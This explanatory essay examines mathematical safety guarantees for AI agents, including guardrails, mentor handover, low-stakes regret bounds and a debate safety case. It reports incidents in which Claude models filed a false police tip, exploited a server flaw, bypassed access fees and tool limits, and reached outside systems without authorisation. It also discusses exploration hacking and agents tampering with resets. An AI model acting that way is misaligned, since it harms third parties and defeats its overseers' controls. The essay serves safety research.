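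The proof resembles the betting arguments used for anytime-valid tests. Under the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's posterior probability can't grow on average. It starts at 1/P*, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/(δP*) is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's posterior always stays above δP*, and so above α. The combined probability of any set of theories is at most 1, so in that case the true theory never drops off the shortlist.

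This guarantee requires caution, and the amount depends on P*. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00005. If the prior halves with each bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory of 100 bits has a P* of about 10⁻³⁰. The shortlist could then include nearly every theory that the data haven't firmly refuted, and some of those may predict harm from almost any action. The operator doesn't know P* and has to assume a lower bound for it. If the full list of theories doesn't include the true one, the proof doesn't apply.

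Bengio and colleagues found this overcaution in an experiment. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 steps, and the machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. A hidden pattern, one of 1,024, determined the average rewards. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Larger values of α allowed more reward and more explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages the theories' predictions, which has no such guarantee.

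The experiment also included a guardrail that knew the true theory, but even that guardrail often let the machine explode when its threshold allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. If every action carried that much risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%. Correctly bounding the risk of each action therefore doesn't make an agent safe throughout its life unless the threshold is low enough for the number of actions it takes. To keep the total risk below 5% over a million steps, an operator could cap each action's risk at one in 20 million, but this would make the guardrail even more overcautious.

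Keeping a long shortlist helps protect against tampering. Suppose two theories differ only in that one counts harm that actually occurs and the other counts harm that gets recorded. No data can distinguish them as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the shortlist until the records first fail, so the guardrail can still reject an action that would corrupt the records.

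### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines this kind of caution with a mentor. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Under this prior, an agent that has received good rewards for a long time has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new.

Suppose the agent assigns probability q to getting −L forever. Its expected value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or below. This must happen once q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is only 0.2% if L is 999.

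New kinds of events raise q. The prior covers all computer programs that could generate the agent's observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs match everything seen so far but switch to a reward of −L the first time a particular event occurs. Until the event occurs, past rewards can't rule these programs out, and they have substantial weight if the event has a short description.

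Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has caused it. Unlike the Bayesian harm bound, which has a failure probability δ, this is an always guarantee that holds on every run, though only for the first occurrence of simple events. Once a mentor has caused E, the protection weakens with each further occurrence.

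The agent also learns to do well. At all but a vanishing share of steps, it performs about as well as its best mentor or better. Mentors take over at random for exploration, but ever more rarely. The expected number of takeovers for safety is finite, and at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment. With γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 6,900 times L. If K(E) + C is 10 bits, L has to be 1,024, and the limit is about 7 million takeovers. At 30 bits, it is about 7 trillion. The actual number may be much lower, but every extra bit doubles the limit. Recognising a real catastrophe from an agent's raw inputs and outputs would probably take far more than 30 bits.

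The paper acknowledges several other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent avoids beneficial novelty as well as dangerous novelty, so it may be unable to achieve things that its mentors can't. The mentors have to be safe even in situations that the agent's earlier actions created. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who takes over from the original agent may then be unable to stop the successor.

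### Safety at each step of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves one theorem about the limit and another about the steps before it. Bengio and colleagues design a Predictor that answers questions with probabilities. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it raises the odds of that harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering.

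The limit result assumes that the Predictor becomes accurate and that the exact posterior would be safe enough behind its guardrail. The second assumption isn't automatically true, because many answers that are each acceptable could add up to serious harm.

For the result at every step, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the Predictor is initialised at random. The extra assumption, stated precisely, is that training never multiplies a band's dangerous share by more than some constant C. It follows that, at any given step of training,

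P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The result depends mostly on the assumption, because the proof only has to average over the bands. The assumption is useful only if C is much smaller than 1/R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million, but if C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

They argue that C should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about, so training doesn't directly steer it towards dangerous answers, though some correlation could still arise by accident. They argue that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.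 The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors could be far from independent, since a single flaw in a network might cause them all. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Tests could show that a proposed R is too small, but couldn't confirm that it is large enough.

The theorem bounds the probability of danger at each training step, but not the probability that a dangerous Predictor appears at some point during training. With a bound of one in a million per step, a run of a million steps could be almost certain to produce a dangerous Predictor. This matters little to a developer who releases only the Predictor from a step chosen in advance, but a system deployed after every update would need a bound covering the whole run.

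The design avoids continuous updates of this kind. Observations from deployment can be used only in a new dataset for a separate training run. But every run carries a risk of producing a dangerous Predictor. If that risk is one in a million per run, the bound on the total risk is 0.1% over 1,000 runs and 10% over 100,000.

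## When is a good long-run average enough?

Guarantees that hold at every step tend to require a mentor who is never dangerous, or to make an agent so cautious that it does little. An operator might accept a weaker guarantee where a small number of mistakes cannot do serious damage. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, named this the low-stakes setting in 2021 and argued that only a system's average behaviour over long periods matters there.

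Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $50, and its developer retrains it after every 1,000 decisions. Even if it gets every decision wrong, it can waste only $50,000 before the developer has a chance to correct it. A large retailer could absorb that loss and judge the agent by its average over the year. If the agent could also make transfers from the retailer's bank account, one bad decision could bankrupt the company no matter how good the agent's average was.

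### The low-stakes bound

The stakes depend on ρ, the most harm that one decision can do, and on k, the number of steps before the system can learn from that decision. Christiano measures this harm by assuming that an aligned system, meaning one that does what its developers intend, makes all the later decisions. For the refund agent, ρ is $50 and k is 1,000.

Christiano's goal is a total loss over T steps, compared with an aligned system, of at most order ρk√T. This is a regret bound with the aligned system as the comparison policy. The average loss per step is then of order ρk/√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constants:

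| Steps | Total loss allowed | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 0.001 |

The average loss goes to zero, so its limsup is at most zero. Unlike a limsup bound alone, the formula also shows how many decisions it takes to guarantee that the average is below a given level. Since no decision loses more than ρ, the bound rules nothing out until T exceeds k², which is one million decisions for the refund agent. The total loss also keeps growing, so the bound suits only harms that an operator is willing to accept in exchange for the value of the agent's work.

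The argument for the bound breaks the total loss into the costs of single decisions. Take k = 1, and imagine that the actual system makes the first t decisions and then hands over to an aligned one. Let W_t be the expected utility of this arrangement. W_0 belongs to a run that is aligned throughout, and W_T to the actual run. Their difference is

W_0 − W_T = (W_0 − W_1) + (W_1 − W_2) + … + (W_(T−1) − W_T)

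because every term in between cancels. In each bracket, the two runs have the same past and an aligned future, so they differ only in who makes decision t. Each bracket is therefore the cost of one decision and can't exceed ρ. If W goes from 10 to 9.7, stays at 9.7 and then falls to 9.5, the three decisions cost 0.3, 0 and 0.2, and the total loss is 0.5.

A learner can then treat each decision as a separate problem. If it has a perfect objective, which gives it an unbiased estimate of each decision's loss, and the losses are convex, then gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, has a total regret of order ρ√T. Roughly, a convex loss has a single valley, so a learner that keeps moving downhill can't end up in the wrong one. The argument still holds when new kinds of input appear. The system may handle them badly for a while, but retraining corrects it, and in a low-stakes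 setting the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm.

Unlike asymptotic optimality, this way of counting attributes the entire loss from a trap to the decision that led into it. But a single trap makes ρ so large that the bound rules out almost nothing.

Christiano admits that the proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but argues that poor optimisation would hold back an aligned system too, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training could find. That seems reasonable as a heuristic, but it weakens the conclusion. If training is bad at finding safe behaviour, the best learnable system may do harm at a steady rate, and the deployed system could do the same without violating the bound. Also, no one can compute the true loss from each decision, since some consequences appear only years later.

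### A safety case built on an error rate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the low-stakes idea to an agent that does AI research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they write that current techniques can't support a strong safety case.

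In their scenario, an AI company runs the agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a research question. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as faking data.

The company trains the agent by debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and break the dispute down into smaller and smaller claims until a human, or a model that imitates one, can judge a single claim. That judgement determines the reward. If the game works as intended, honesty is the winning strategy even on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

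The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training stops the error rate from drifting past a somewhat higher level ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

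The first claim has a serious gap. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. The second claim is threatened by obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer protocol, in which one debater proposes subclaims and the other assigns probabilities to them, will remove this threat. Even under that protocol, a debater might defend a false answer by using the same term in different senses in different subclaims.

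The third claim relies on online training, meaning training that continues during deployment. The developer uses debate to evaluate every answer and action, and retrains the system every k steps with the same rewards as before. A model that behaved well in its original training but differently afterwards would therefore face the same training pressure in deployment. The developer still has to show that the updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

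Since debate leaves some errors, the total loss has an extra term. Buhl and colleagues give its order as ρk√T + ρε′T, so the average loss per step is of order

ρk/√T + ρε′

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.1%, the bound on the average loss is 0.101 after a million steps and 0.002 after ten billion, and it never falls below 0.001. The bound on the limsup of the average loss is therefore ρε′ instead of zero.

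Buhl and colleagues call their argument an "asymptotic guarantee", which is easy to confuse with a limsup bound. They mean an argument that good performance in training implies approximate alignment. The research agenda of their institute, UK AISI, defines the term as a proof that a process with enough resources, such as training time and good human data, will meet a specification. The limit in such a proof is over training resources, while the limit in a limsup bound is over deployment steps. If training had succeeded, the error bound would apply to familiar tasks from the first day of deployment, which a limsup bound doesn't ensure. But a proof about "enough" resources doesn't establish that a particular training run had enough, so the developer needs separate evidence that it did.

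### How many bad actions does it take?

The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could add up to an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues can't predict which errors the debates will miss, so they treat each one as if a maximally competent adversary had chosen it. They then have to show that the agent won't make Z such errors before the next reset.

Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes Z = 10 bad actions. The expected number of errors is one. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. If Z were five, the chance of sabotage would be about 0.4%, roughly 34,000 times as high. Z could well fall during a deployment, because online training may make the agent more capable. Buhl and colleagues list this among the ways their argument could fail.

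Whether the errors are independent matters even more than Z. UK AISI's agenda points out that guarantees from learning theory usually allow a small fraction ε of failures and treat them as random, whereas an advanced system might control where its failures occur. Suppose the agent makes no errors in nine runs out of ten, and ten errors in the remaining one. Its error rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of sabotage is 10% per run. At two runs a day, the company could expect sabotage about once every five days.

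By Markov's inequality, an agent with this error rate has at most a 10% chance of making ten or more errors in a run. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require an error rate of one in 100 million. Buhl and colleagues are very cautious about how bad each error is, but their proposed calculation of the number of errors starts from its expected value, and an expected value of one doesn't rule out ten errors. A cap on the errors in every run would rule that out, but it is close to an always guarantee and harder to prove than an average.

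One reason for optimism is that human judges may be worst at noticing the errors that matter least. This is plausible for accidental errors, but much less plausible for errors that a system selects because the judges will miss them.

Two other ideas in the UK AISI agenda would limit a system's control over its failures. One is to average over many outputs so that nobody acts on any single response, which works only if the errors don't all point the same way. The other, "unexploitable search", is meant for open-ended requests such as coding tasks, which have a huge number of acceptable answers. A system with a hidden goal could pick answers that leave openings for later exploits, and forcing it to choose at random among the acceptable ones would prevent this. The agenda lists both the theory and the testing of this idea as open problems.

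### Harm in small pieces

Low stakes rule out sudden disasters, but slow ones can still happen. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what the steps added up to.

The regret bound assumes a perfect objective, so it doesn't limit harm that the reward fails to register. Suppose ρ = 1, and each decision also makes a company's software slightly harder for people to understand, an unregistered harm of 0.001. Training never reduces this harm. After ten million decisions it adds up to 10,000, as much as 10,000 of the worst single mistakes. Christiano regards the low-stakes setting as a way to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and doesn't claim that it solves that problem.

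In the debate sketch, the equivalent danger is a series of papers that contain no false statements but each mislead readers a little. Resetting the datacentre wipes whatever the agent has stored there, but not the papers, which the developers keep and build on. At two runs a day, the agent would produce 730 papers in a year. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about whether a paper is true might not catch papers that mislead in this way, and hope that debates about the agent's individual actions would help.

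### How long until someone notices?

In the sketch, k can be small because a debate evaluates every action. If the debates miss an error, the real delay lasts until someone notices it another way. Several incidents that came to light in 2026 give an idea of how long this can take.

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police learned of this only when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They criticised the company for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder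 tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

The website's records list the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. That is little evidence that ρ was small, because ρ depends on the harm such an action could have caused. A more convincing tip might have taken detectives away from a real lead.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip in one of four categories. In the others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or a fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred.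 Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate a harm rate from it.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. If one tendency causes many of the errors, they will cluster in tasks that trigger it, even if the model isn't acting strategically. This is another reason to doubt calculations that treat errors as independent.

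For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a delay of 81 days means k = 81,000. With ρ = 1, the average loss that the low-stakes bound allows then doesn't fall to 0.1 until step 656 billion, after 1.8 million years. Part of that wait is due to slack in the bound. If losses are convex, a developer could run k learners in rotation, so that each one gets feedback on its last decision before its next turn. Each learner makes T/k decisions and has regret of order ρ√(T/k), so their total regret is of order ρ√(kT). The average loss allowed then falls to 0.1 after 8.1 million steps, which still takes 22 years.

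These incidents show that a developer with full transcripts can take months to find a problem. They don't test the debate sketch, since nobody was evaluating the model's actions by debate and retraining it as it went along. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One of these, in January 2026, was earlier than the incidents above and took longer to find. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, left out the set that contained it, and staff came across that set only in August.

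Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, which would satisfy almost any bound on an average. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. The rate is one in 2.3 million among the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search flagged for closer review.

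A different setup produced a much higher rate. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The test isn't representative of ordinary use, and the two counts may not be based on the same standard of severity. Still, a low average over one mixture of tasks and permissions is no evidence that the average will be low over another.

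### Keeping the stakes low

Defenders of averages can respond by limiting what the agent can do. A cap on refunds lowers ρ directly. In the debate sketch, the offline datacentre leaves the agent few ways to affect the world, and the resets limit how many errors it can coordinate.

Each of these measures has to hold all the time. A claim that no decision can cause harm greater than ρ is an always guarantee about the agent's surroundings rather than its choices. Anthropic's four security incidents show how such a guarantee can fail. The company's testing partner had set up the tests to run without internet access, and the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected the models to the open internet. The damage they could do rose at once, and no one could have predicted this from their past error rates.

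Resets can fail too. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset mechanism. Separate runs also use the same model, so they might arrive at the same plan without communicating. Bad actions would then accumulate across runs, and limiting the number in each run would no longer be enough.

For important outputs, the developers add a stricter check. A separately trained "checker" version of the model debates each finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it is judged true in every debate. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would pass ten in a row about once in ten million times. But a paper that exploited a blind spot shared by all the debates might pass every one.

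One can also shorten the delay. After the October report, Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works reliably. According to Rijo, the company says this monitoring blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. For the actions it catches, the delay is zero and the damage is an interrupted task. The remaining risk comes from the actions it misses, where the old delay still applies.

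If a single decision could be catastrophic whatever the precautions, the third and fourth claims of the debate safety case fail. The fourth is false by definition. The third fails because retraining comes too late to undo the first serious error, and the developer would need other evidence that the model isn't merely pretending to be aligned. Buhl and colleagues suggest, as a partial fix, holding debates over candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, and generating many candidates to reduce the remaining error further.

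They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. They think their argument is most useful in an earlier period, when somewhat less capable systems under tight restrictions could do the research needed to make later ones safe. A developer who relied on it then would have to notice when that period had ended, and couldn't tell from the agent's average error rate, because the same rate becomes more dangerous as Z falls.
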